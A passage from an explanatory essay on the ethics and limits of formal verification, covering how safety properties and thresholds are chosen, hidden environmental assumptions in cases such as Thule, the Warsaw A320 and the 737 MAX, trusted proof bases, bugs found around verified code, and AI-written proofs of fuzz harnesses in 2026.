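Designers also choose what counts as an obstacle. Drechsler and Lüth mention that the safety literature specifies a minimum diameter of 8 centimetres for a worker's leg. A figure meant for adults in a factory may not suit a street with toddlers. The sensors in their model also report only points, so the car cannot tell five people from one. A designer could group nearby points into objects and have the car hit as few objects as possible when it cannot avoid a collision. Drechsler and Lüth call this an ethical decision by the designer. For example, five people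 standing close together might count as one object and three separate bollards as three, and the car would then steer into the people.

### Assigning blame in a definition

A property can also settle in advance who is at fault. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call a robot safe, roughly, if no collision can happen for which the robot is to blame. They proved four versions of this:

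| Version | What the robot must do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch a stationary obstacle | Nothing, as nothing else moves |
| Passive safety | Never touch anything while it is moving | Avoiding the robot once it has stopped |
| Passive friendly safety | Also stop far enough away for others to brake | Braking in time |
| Passive orientation safety | Avoid what it can see, and drive cautiously enough for the limits of its view | Avoiding it from where it cannot see |

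Mitsch and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. The formula for passive safety applies only while the robot is moving, so a crash into a stopped robot cannot violate it.

The friendly version requires more room. If others travel at up to V, brake at a rate of at least b and react within a time τ, the robot must stop with a gap of more than

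```
V²/(2b) + τV
```

The first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance covered before braking begins. For a cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second who brakes at 2.5 metres a second squared and reacts within one second, the gap is 5 + 5 = 10 metres. A cyclist who takes two seconds to react would need 15 metres. If the designers assumed one second and the robot leaves just over 10 metres, the slower cyclist may hit it. The theorem still holds, because the cyclist did not meet its assumption, and people who read only the theorem may conclude that the cyclist was at fault. Whoever chose the value of τ gave every cyclist in town a duty to react within one second, presumably without consulting them.

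### Recurring mistakes

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness or progress property requires that something good eventually happens. A specification with only safety properties may be trivial to satisfy. As Mitsch and colleagues observe, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. A bank that makes no loans also obeys the credit rule, and a pump that never pumps cannot overdose anyone. One can detect this mistake by asking whether a switched-off machine would satisfy the specification.

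Progress is harder to prove, because other people can prevent it. To prove that their robot can cross an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since otherwise it could block the robot's path forever. Even then, the theorem establishes only that the robot can get across if it makes the right choices. They needed further theorems, with deadlines, to show that a robot always makes such choices in time. A buyer who is told that progress has been proved should ask whether the proof shows only that the robot can reach its goal, or that it will do so by a deadline.

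Another mistake is to prove whatever is easiest to write down. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines a European Union rule that lorry drivers may drive at most nine hours a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. The rule is meant to improve drivers' working conditions and road safety, but hours are much easier to formalise than tiredness. A driver who was up all night with a sick child can obey the rule and still fall asleep at the wheel. Guintchev and colleagues think it makes sense to automate a legal decision only where numbers or something similar can faithfully express the behaviour in question. If every property in a specification concerns a quantity the system already recorded, the properties may have been chosen because they were easy to write down.

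A system can meet an average requirement while failing a minority. Suppose the specification for an automatic brake requires it to detect at least 99 per cent of pedestrians. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, 20 use wheelchairs. The brake detects 979 of the 980 who walk and 12 of the 20 in wheelchairs. It passes because it detects 99.1 per cent of pedestrians overall, but it misses 40 per cent of wheelchair users. Requiring 99 per cent for each group would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought of wheelchair users as a group. Any property that includes a rate or a mean without "for each" is therefore worth checking again.

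Thresholds can come from people who will never bear the risk, as did the pump's limit of 10, the 8-centimetre leg and the one-second reaction time. Such a number usually looks reasonable until someone asks where it came from and finds that nobody knows, or that it came from a different setting.

### Who can read the specification

Drechsler and Lüth's case for formal specifications depends on people being able to see the choices those specifications contain. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can. They gave 62 adults the rules for a game of capture the flag, an explanation of a logic for describing events over time, and practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 specifications for the blue team's movements. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game for blue. If a specification was not valid, the participant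 had to decide whether it was impossible to satisfy or allowed blue to lose.

On average, people were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three answers. They tended to approve what they saw. They did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Putting the formula into indented English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to do better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed such specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the researchers making it.

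This is bad news for a company that shows patients or cyclists a specification and asks whether they agree to it. The people it consults may well say yes to a dangerous one. It would be wrong to conclude that nobody can read any formula, since most of the participants were beginners and the puzzles were harder than the credit rule. But short formulas can mislead too. Guintchev and colleagues wrote the driving-time rule in a formal language, and the central line is this:

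```
is_weeklyDP w ==> all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2
```

In words, if `w` is a proper weekly record of driving periods, then every period is at most ten hours and at most two are over nine. An "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever the "if" part is false. A driver whose record is not in the proper format therefore automatically complies with the rule, unless another part of the system rejects the record. The English version of the law does not have this loophole, and a lawyer reading the formula could easily miss it. Guintchev and colleagues favor neither language. They find that ordinary language is understandable but leaves programmers to settle its ambiguities, while formal language is precise but incomprehensible to non-experts.

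Drechsler and Lüth are still right that a system that makes decisions by software has to contain those decisions in some form, and that without a specification they are scattered through code that even fewer people can read. The gaps in the credit rule could be found because the rule is one line long and exact. An expert working for the people in South could find them too and explain to them what the rule means. Formalising a choice therefore lets experts challenge it, but others can do so only if someone explains it to them. Given the tendency to approve, the explanation should probably include the worst thing that the property allows. "The robot never touches anyone while moving" sounds reassuring, but most cyclists would also want to know that it may stop one metre in front of them.

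### A procedure for choosing

The mistakes above suggest a procedure. The makers first list the harms that the system could cause, before they look at what its model can express. Next to each harm they write down who would suffer it, including people who will never buy or operate the system. They then give each harm a property, or write "none" and say what they will do instead. Finally they record who approved each entry, and they do this for the gaps as well. For an invented delivery robot that uses pavements and cycle paths, part of the list might look like this:

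| Harm | Who suffers it | Property | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs into someone | Anyone nearby | No contact while moving | Chief engineer |
| Robot stops too close to a cyclist | Cyclists, especially those slow to react | Stops with a gap of over 15 metres | Chief engineer, after meeting a cyclists' group |
| Robot blocks a dropped kerb | Wheelchair users | Moves off within 20 seconds | Chief engineer, after trials with wheelchair users |
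| Robot frightens a guide dog | Blind people | None; trials with dogs before launch | Head of safety |
| Couriers lose work | Couriers | None; no action | Chief executive |

Writing the list may reveal conflicts between requirements. On a busy street there may be no place at least 15 metres from the nearest cyclist, so a robot that has to leave the kerb within 20 seconds cannot always meet both requirements. Mitsch and colleagues observe that safety and progress can conflict in this way. The makers then have to decide whether to put the cyclist or the wheelchair user first, or keep the robot off that street, and the list shows who made the decision.

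The list will never be complete, for the reason Floridi and colleagues gave about the camera, but it is still worth making. Makers who asked wheelchair users about the robot and still missed something have a much better excuse than makers who never asked. Consulting people does not shift the responsibility to them, however. A cyclists' group that accepted 15 metres, for example, relied on the engineers to know how cyclists brake.

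The drawbacks are that meetings and trials take time and that a company may be reluctant to keep a signed record of harms it decided to do nothing about, because a court might read it later. But the company has made that decision whether or not anyone signs it, and leaving it unrecorded does not help the couriers.

### Proving a harmful system safe

The procedure assumes that the system is worth having. In *Proof Automation*, a university course on software that helps people write proofs, the lecturer recalls once thinking, "Of course we want to make autonomous helicopters safe!" The slides then replace "autonomous helicopters" with "military drones" and add questions about who benefits, who is responsible, whether taking part is inherently bad, and whether the good outweighs the bad. The lecturer had taken it as an axiom that verification is good in itself, but came to see it as a dual-use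 technology that makes both great good and great evil easier to do.

"Safe" is ambiguous for a weapon. Proving that a drone obeys only its own operators would protect everyone from a hijacker, but it would also make the drone more dependable at killing the people its operators select. Those people are among the ones harmed, and no maker will consult them. The same property can hold for a drone that defends a town and for one that attacks it.

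The argument that the drone will fly anyway, and that verifying it will reduce accidental deaths, is a serious defence of the work if the number of flights stays the same. But commanders may use a weapon more once they trust it. If proof halves accidental deaths from 10 to 5 per 1,000 flights, but flights rise from 1,000 to 3,000, accidental deaths rise from 10 to 15. These figures exclude the people the drone kills on purpose. Parnas rejected much the same defence from colleagues who took money for the missile shield.

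Whether it is good to verify a drone depends on what the drone is for and which property is being verified. If the use of force is justified, the operators owe bystanders good evidence that the weapon will not go astray, and a proof may be part of that evidence. If the use of force is not justified, a proof that the drone reliably reaches its target makes matters worse, but a proof that it always obeys an order to abort might still save lives. Even the abort proof is morally uncomfortable, because the researchers who provide it may also make the operators more confident about launching the drone.

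The course refers students to the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Under the code, all people are stakeholders in computing, and professionals should avoid harm and make the public good their central concern. It therefore covers people whom a military customer's specification leaves out. The code doesn't settle whether a student should accept a particular sponsor's money, and the lecturer doesn't try to. The slides suggest confronting those responsible (which is "not always safe"), asking a mentor or friend, and getting involved in the policy of one's department, profession or country.

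## Stating what is assumed about the world

An environmental assumption is a condition on hardware, users or surroundings that a proof takes as given, such as the cyclist's reaction time in the proof about the robot. If the assumption is false, the system may hurt somebody even though the proof is valid.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They were right. The station was picking up its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

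Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would not have prevented the alarm. Designers begin with a model of the part of the world their system will deal with. The model has to leave things out, so a model for giving drugs might include the patient's weight but not the patient's taste in music. The designers then write both the program and the specification in terms of this model. A proof relates the program to the specification, but it does not relate the model to the world. If the model contains missiles and aircraft but no moon, the program and the specification can agree on how to classify an echo from the moon and both be wrong.

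Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", a term he thought was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He did think proofs were useful, because trying to write one makes people spell out their model and often exposes confusion in it, but he saw no reason to expect that this would make anyone think of the moon. Simulations have the same limitation, since they also run on a model. Only experience in the real setting tests the model itself, and nobody wants to get that experience with a system for fighting nuclear wars.

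Smith also described a dilemma about operators. Engineers can prove very little about what people will do, so it is easier to prove things about a system without them. But at Thule people caught the mistake, and makers who remove operators to simplify a proof may be removing the only part of the system that could have recognized the moon. Designers often try to avoid this dilemma by specifying what the system does in response to each operator action. Smith objected that they then tend to prove that the system will raise the voltage on some wire, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real.

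### Whether a proof can be about a machine

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee what a program will do. He accepted that deduction can establish the properties of algorithms, because they are logical structures. But he argued that a program running on a computer is part of a physical chain of causes, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.

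In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists accused Fetzer of attacking a parody, because verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. They said their aim was trustworthy systems, whose developers would be willing to face the public and take responsibility for the consequences. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such promises. He denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

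Hoare wrote that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise (1989) left out those four words when he quoted the sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise answered that restoring the words would not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applies. If it means the model, the proof is possible but only as useful as the model is accurate.

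Barwise answered Fetzer that program verification is a branch of applied mathematics, and no worse off than the others. A theorem about a model corresponds to a fact about the world to the extent that the model fits. The fit usually can't be proved, but there can be good evidence for it, and a belief based on that evidence is justified even though it is conditional on the fit. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting that condition and treating the model as the thing itself. He also reported that three verification researchers had replied to Fetzer that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but comes close enough to make his objection unimportant. If Fetzer's argument ruled out useful models of gates, it would also rule out physics.

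Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if everything satisfies the specification, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even when the program runs on real hardware. The argument is clever, but it gives no assurance to a patient attached to a pump, because such a specification requires nothing of the pump. Once the specification requires the machine to do something physical, Fetzer is right that a proof can't make us certain the machine will do it. That matters less than he thought, because nobody is certain about bridges either, and engineers still have good reason to calculate the loads on them.

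Somebody therefore has to deal with the conditions. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who would give up testing altogether. He writes that every assumption needs some kind of attention, though not necessarily a proof. The developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test the code they assumed to be correct in their proof, unverified configurations, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended.

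The evidence is much better for some conditions than for others. Barwise was fairly confident about models of computers, because people build computers and know how they work. He was much less confident about models of users, which he wrote are harder to build than models of the solar system. They may have to include what users believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can use a mouse quickly.

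### How assumptions enter the argument

The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out a scheme that he developed with Pamela Zave. With W for the world, where he writes E for the environment, it is:

```
W, S ⊢ R
```

R is the requirement, something people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which covers only what the machine does at its boundary, through its sensors and switches. W is what the world does regardless of the machine. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S, without any other knowledge of the world. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing", because what customers want always lies outside the machine.

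One of Jackson's examples is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. These facts belong to W. S requires the machine to switch off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car rises 11 inches after the motor stops, the car will end up 2.75 inches above the floor and someone may trip, even though the machine still satisfies S.

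The same scheme fits the infusion pump that killed a child. R is that the pump never overdoses a patient, S is the limit of 10 units an hour, and W has to include the assumption that this limit is safe for everyone on the pump. With a limit for each patient in S, W would instead include the assumption that staff enter the right one. Makers always have some choice about what to build and what to assume. Assuming more usually makes the proof easier, but it leaves more for other people to get right. (Assumptions that contradict one another make the proof easiest of all, because any requirement follows from them.)

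Jackson insists that W should describe the world as it will be after the machine arrives. This is hard because people change their habits. Nurses who know a pump has a limit may check their own entries less carefully, so an error rate measured before the pump arrived may be too low afterwards.

Jackson also wants every basic term to have a written rule for recognising what it refers to. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thinks that a clear rule for what "shut" meant would have made this mistake harder to make.

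### An aircraft that had landed

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records that two of the 70 people on board died. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the control tower had warned the crew of windshear (a sudden change in the wind), which another Lufthansa crew had just reported. The pilot flew the approach faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing-gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. As a result, the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) and the thrust reversers (which direct the engines' thrust forwards) deployed about nine seconds late.

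There was a good reason for the computer to wait, since reversers that open in flight can bring an aircraft down. In simplified form, the argument for the design was:

| Part of the argument | At Warsaw |
|---|---|
| R: spoilers and reversers work whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air | Failed for about nine seconds |
| S: the computer allows them when both main legs are compressed | Held |
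| W: both main legs are compressed when the aircraft is on the runway, and not in the air | False |

Relying on W protected people against one danger, because the legs are not compressed in flight, but W was false for a fast, light landing. The manual's advice made that kind of landing more likely in windshear. Anyone who knew both the advice and the logic could have seen that following the advice made W more likely to be false.

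*The 1993 Warsaw Accident*, a chart of the causes, includes other factors, such as a passing weather front and wheel brakes that were also late because the tyres were aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water. It also lists a mismatch between what the design did and what the crew expected, with question marks beside the crew's training and the airline's procedures. Such an aircraft lands at roughly 70 metres a second, so it covers 630 metres of runway in nine seconds. That is a lot, but it doesn't by itself show how much the logic contributed. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warns that nobody can judge whether an effect was important without numbers, particularly in discussions of a computer's role.

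Assumptions about people can be just as dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor triggered a function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and counter it within a few seconds. The crews faced several other warnings at the same time, and before the first crash the pilots' manuals did not describe the function.

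Both accidents matter here because they could have happened even if a flawless proof had shown that the software met its specification. Neither involved a failed formal proof.

### Counting on one failure at a time

Proofs about an airliner's computers assume a limit on hardware faults, which Abramson and Pike call the "maximum fault assumption". They add that people arguing about verification sometimes gloss over such assumptions. The difference this one can make is easy to calculate.

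Imagine an aircraft with four computers that must agree on how to move the rudder. Its makers have proved that the working computers will always agree correctly as long as no more than one has failed. Each computer fails with a probability p of 10⁻⁴ in any hour, independently of the others, and all four are working when the hour begins. There are six ways to choose a pair from four computers, and each pair fails with probability p², so:

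```
P(two or more fail) ≈ 6p² = 6 × (10⁻⁴)² = 6 × 10⁻⁸
```

If the target is 10⁻⁹ an hour, this rate is 60 times too high. Two failures might not cause a crash, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the system to survive them, so the makers cannot use it to show that they have met the target.

The calculation also depends on all four computers working at the start of every hour. If mechanics can replace a failed computer only after a ten-hour flight, each computer has about a one in a thousand chance of failing during the flight. The chance of at least two failures is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶ a flight, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour on average, which is another ten times higher even though the computers and the theorem are the same.

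The assumption of independence is more doubtful. The four computers may share a power supply, a cooling fan or a bug, and in the experiment with 27 versions of a program, even separately written versions often failed together. If 1 per cent of each computer's failures come from a cause that stops all four at once, the probability of such a failure is 10⁻⁶ an hour.

| Design | Chance per hour of too many failures, if all are independent | The same, if 1 per cent of failures are shared |
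|---|---|---|
| Four computers, p = 10⁻⁴, one may fail | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four better computers, p = 10⁻⁵, one may fail | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seven computers, p = 10⁻⁴, two may fail | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the computers fail independently, buying better ones or adding three more meets the target. If some failures are shared, neither comes close, and the three extra computers make almost no difference. When p is 10⁻⁴, shared causes must account for fewer than one failure in 100,000 to meet the target, however many computers there are. Establishing that takes people who know about wiring, heat and lightning, because the proof cannot do it, and even they may not be able to justify so small a number.

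### Writing down, handing over and watching

The people who make a proof know what it assumes, so they have a duty to write the assumptions down, even though they are often the wrong people to judge them. Jackson adds that engineers come to understand the environment, and show that they understand it, by describing it and going over the description with experts.

No list of such assumptions can be complete. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from a supplier under a contract that guarantees satisfaction. The contract would have to specify the temperature, but also that the refrigerator not weigh more than a ton or fling things out at high speed when the door opens. The buyer, in turn, can't complain about the temperature after switching on a toaster inside it. Ladkin suggests a more manageable standard, that the specification rule out every danger expressible in the terms it already uses.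 In his example of a door and a horse, whoever writes the specification must decide whether to shut the door before the horse bolts, but need not have thought of poisonous oil on the hinges. This check is useful, but it would have helped at Thule only if the specification already had a term for the moon.

Finding what is missing therefore takes people with different knowledge, so the makers' next duty is to give them the list. Jackson's scheme lets programmers check the program against S without knowing anything about lifts, and lets people who know about lifts check W without reading any code. Ladkin would make the safety requirements as public as possible, so that users and neighbours can see what they are getting into and check for themselves. The same reasoning applies to assumptions. Some firms will object that publication helps competitors or attackers. That may justify withholding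 some details, but it does not justify withholding an assumption from the people who are supposed to make it true, as Boeing's pilots were.

Assumptions can also become false later, so somebody has to watch them. Ladkin counts runtime verification, in which software checks a system's behaviour while it runs, among the methods that are ready for industrial use. Other assumptions need only a person who knows what to look for:

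| Assumption | Who can check it beforehand | Sign in service that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units an hour is safe for every patient on the pump | Doctors and pharmacists | A prescription with a lower maximum |
| The lift rises 8 inches after the motor stops | Brake engineers | The car stops above the floor |
| Both legs are compressed on the runway | Pilots and landing-gear engineers | A gap between touchdown and spoilers |
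| The four computers fail independently | Electrical and cooling engineers | Two computers fail in the same hour |

Suppose 1,000 of the aircraft with four computers each fly 3,000 hours a year, or three million hours in all. At the target rate, two computers on the same aircraft should fail in the same hour about once in 330 years across the whole fleet. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, it will happen about three times a year. The makers should therefore doubt their figures after the first such event, even if the aircraft lands safely and nobody on board notices. But they will learn of it only if airlines record and report these failures, and waiting for such reports exposes passengers to the danger, so it is no substitute for checking the power supply first.

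### When ignorance is an excuse

John, who knocked Mary over by pressing what he thought was a light switch, had an excuse unless he was at fault for the mistake. The same is true of people who rely on a false assumption. Suppose a pump's makers assume that no drug will damage its tubing, write this down, and have chemists test every drug then in use. Years later, a new drug dissolves the tubing and injures a patient. The makers owe the patient an explanation and perhaps help, but they are not to blame. If the hospital tells them what happened and they do nothing, however, they are to blame if the drug injures another patient.

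Makers who never wrote the assumption down have a much weaker excuse, because they gave chemists no chance to object to it.

The designers at Thule are a harder case. Smith defends them against the charge of sloppiness because realistic models are extremely difficult to build. That is true, and the moon is easier to pick out in hindsight from all the other things that might reflect a radar signal. But the US Army had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946, so the designers could have learned of the problem by asking a radar expert what else in the sky could return an echo. On the strict view of culpable ignorance, they are to blame only if they knowingly skipped that question. On a less demanding view, the chance of starting a nuclear war was reason enough to ask a great many people. If they did ask, and the experts didn't think of the moon either, they have a good excuse.

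Boeing has a poor excuse for assuming that pilots would respond quickly to the fault. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator. One slow response doesn't prove that most pilots would be slow, but it gave Boeing good reason to test more of them before relying on the assumption, and the first crash gave it a much stronger reason.

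Telling users about an assumption can move some of the responsibility to them. A hospital that knows a pump is only for adults and connects it to a child is responsible for that choice. But the makers must tell people who can act on the information, in a form they will notice. If a crew cannot reliably diagnose a fault in three seconds while several alarms are sounding, stating the three-second limit in the manual does not make the crew responsible for missing it.

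## Checking the theorem, the proof and the tools

A proof is worth relying on only if somebody has good reason to think it is correct. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that mathematicians have good reason to trust a proof only once their colleagues have worked with it. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, look for a simpler version and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake is likely to come to light.

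De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that nobody would read a proof about a program, sketch it on a napkin or stop a colleague to explain it. They called such proofs "long and involved but shallow", in a passage that Abramson and Pike quote. They did not think a machine that wrote the proofs would help, because the programmer would come back after some hours to find thousands of lines of proof and the word "verified", with little idea of what to conclude from it.

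### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The usual reply is that a machine can check the proof. Abramson and Pike point out that proof checkers now let people check a proof without reading it, if its makers publish it. Kleppmann gives the same reply for proofs by AI systems, since the checker will reject any nonsense an AI writes and the AI will have to try again.

This is right about the steps of a proof, and it is a large gain, because Bowen found that most hand proofs about programs were wrong. But a checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms it is given. If the file about the infusion pump defines an overdose as more than a million units an hour, the checker will correctly accept a proof that the pump never gives an overdose.

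A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the pump, this includes the definition of an overdose, the exact wording of the theorem, the axioms, the model of the processor, the proof checker, and any unverified code that runs alongside the verified code, such as the routine that drives the motor. Someone still has to read the trusted base, even though the proof itself no longer needs a human reader.

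### Axioms that contradict one another

In 1999 the computer scientist John Rushby published a theory, with a machine-checked proof, about a class of protocols for computers that have to work together. Reviewers examined the paper several times, and two or three dozen other papers cited it, including one by Pike. The paper presented the theory only informally, so when Pike was later unsure about a few details, he looked at the original specification, which was public. According to Abramson and Pike, three of the four fundamental axioms were inconsistent and failed to describe the systems they were about. The main ideas were sound, and Pike published corrections in 2006.

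Such a mistake can look harmless. In an invented example, C(t) is the whole number that a computer's clock shows at time t, and an engineer writes this axiom to express that the clock moves forward:

```
if t₁ < t₂ then C(t₁) < C(t₂)
```

There are infinitely many moments between noon and one second past noon. Under this axiom, the clock must show a different whole number at each of them, and all these numbers must lie between the readings at noon and a second later. Only finitely many whole numbers lie in that range, so no clock can satisfy the axiom. Replacing the second `<` with `≤` would fix it.

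Anything at all follows from axioms that contradict one another. Suppose that some statement A and its opposite both follow from them. Then:

```
1. A                          (from the axioms)
2. A, or the pump is safe     (from 1)
3. not A                      (from the axioms)
4. the pump is safe           (from 2 and 3)
```

People use the last step all the time. For example, if it is Monday or Tuesday, and it is not Monday, it must be Tuesday. The makers could prove in the same way that the pump is dangerous, but they have no reason to try, so they may never notice that anything is wrong.

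Assumptions about a single program can have the same effect:

```
{requested ≤ 2 and requested ≥ 3} rate := 5000 {rate ≤ 10}
```

This Hoare triple is true because it covers only runs in which the nurse's request is both at most 2 and at least 3, and no such runs exist. A valid proof is called vacuous if it establishes nothing of interest, either because its assumptions cannot all hold or because its property is trivial. Finding one case in which all the assumptions are true rules out the first problem. For the child's pump, whose precondition was `requested ≤ 2`, a request of 1 is such a case.

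Abramson and Pike use the story against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, since it shows that somebody did read a program proof. But it supports De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument about equally well. For seven years people cited the theory without noticing what was wrong with its axioms. Pike noticed when he tried to understand it in detail, which is the kind of attention they thought proofs needed. Rushby deserves some credit for having published everything required to find the mistake. Those who only cited the paper did nothing unusual, but an engineer who built the theory into an aircraft would have had a duty to the passengers to check the axioms.

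### Faults around verified code

Two older studies looked for bugs in verified software. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. The researchers generated random programs in C, translated each with several compilers, ran the translated programs and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found some in every compiler they tested.

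One of those compilers was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the program's text and was then unverified. Another was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of the number that one instruction can hold. The verified middle part had none of the bugs that the researchers found in the middle parts of the other compilers. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's newest version and had not found a case where it produced wrong code.

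Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach in 2017, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had verified that the systems would keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. After more than eight months of searching, they had found none in the verified protocols.

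Both studies are good evidence that proof works, since the verified parts held up very well. They also show that a team with a proof should keep testing, and should test hardest in the places where these researchers found all their bugs.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent example of the same pattern. Fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, exposed a bug when it was run on a verified version of the compression library zlib. The bug was in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program and its proof were written. The runtime is support code that runs underneath the program, and it could write past the end of a block of memory.

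Proof checkers can have bugs. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel. Its makers fuzzed it and an unverified rival with about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the rival turned out to have five bugs, two of which only the fuzzing uncovered. The makers fuzzed Keel even though they had already proved it correct, because fuzzing tests what the proof assumes, such as how a real compiler and real memory behave.

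### What AI systems proved in 2026

Proofs too long for anyone to read are now routine. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, released work in which Claude turned existing tests into theorems. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries on random input. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass the input to the library. Running a harness shows only that the library did not crash on the inputs it received, whereas the theorems cover every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

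*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Software combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds code that makes the program crash if it misuses memory. It then generates the theorem, so nobody writes a specification by hand. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq, a proof checker, verifies it. Tom Smith puts the total at 180 million lines.

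The guarantee is that the program ends normally, without misusing memory or failing any of its own internal checks, under these conditions:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Inputs smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A model of a RISC-V processor | Other processors, including those in most phones and laptops |
| A model of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Other operating systems, or Linux where it departs from the model |
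| A program that does one thing at a time | Programs that run several threads at once |
| The calls that the harness makes | Any other way of using the library |

Lim and colleagues think the last row matters most, and they wrote a small library to show why. A program uses the library to open a stream of data, read it in pieces, and close it. Before each read, the library should compare the size of the request with the amount of data left, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole stream. If the stream holds 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 bytes twice, 24 bytes are left after the first read. The library still allows the second request, because 40 is less than 64, and reads 16 bytes of memory that do not belong to the stream. The harness reads only once before closing the stream, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is true, and the proof succeeds.

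This example shows that a library can be faulty in ordinary use even after somebody has correctly proved its harness safe, though it does not show that any of the 123 libraries has such a bug. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. They offer these harnesses as challenges because proofs about sequences of any length are considerably harder.

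Besides producing theorems, the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which ordinary fuzzing is unlikely to reach. When Claude found a bug, it changed the library and proved the theorem for the new version, so anyone still running the old version has the bug and is not covered by the proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. Publishing the unproved specifications lets users distinguish a failed proof attempt from a library that nobody tried to verify.

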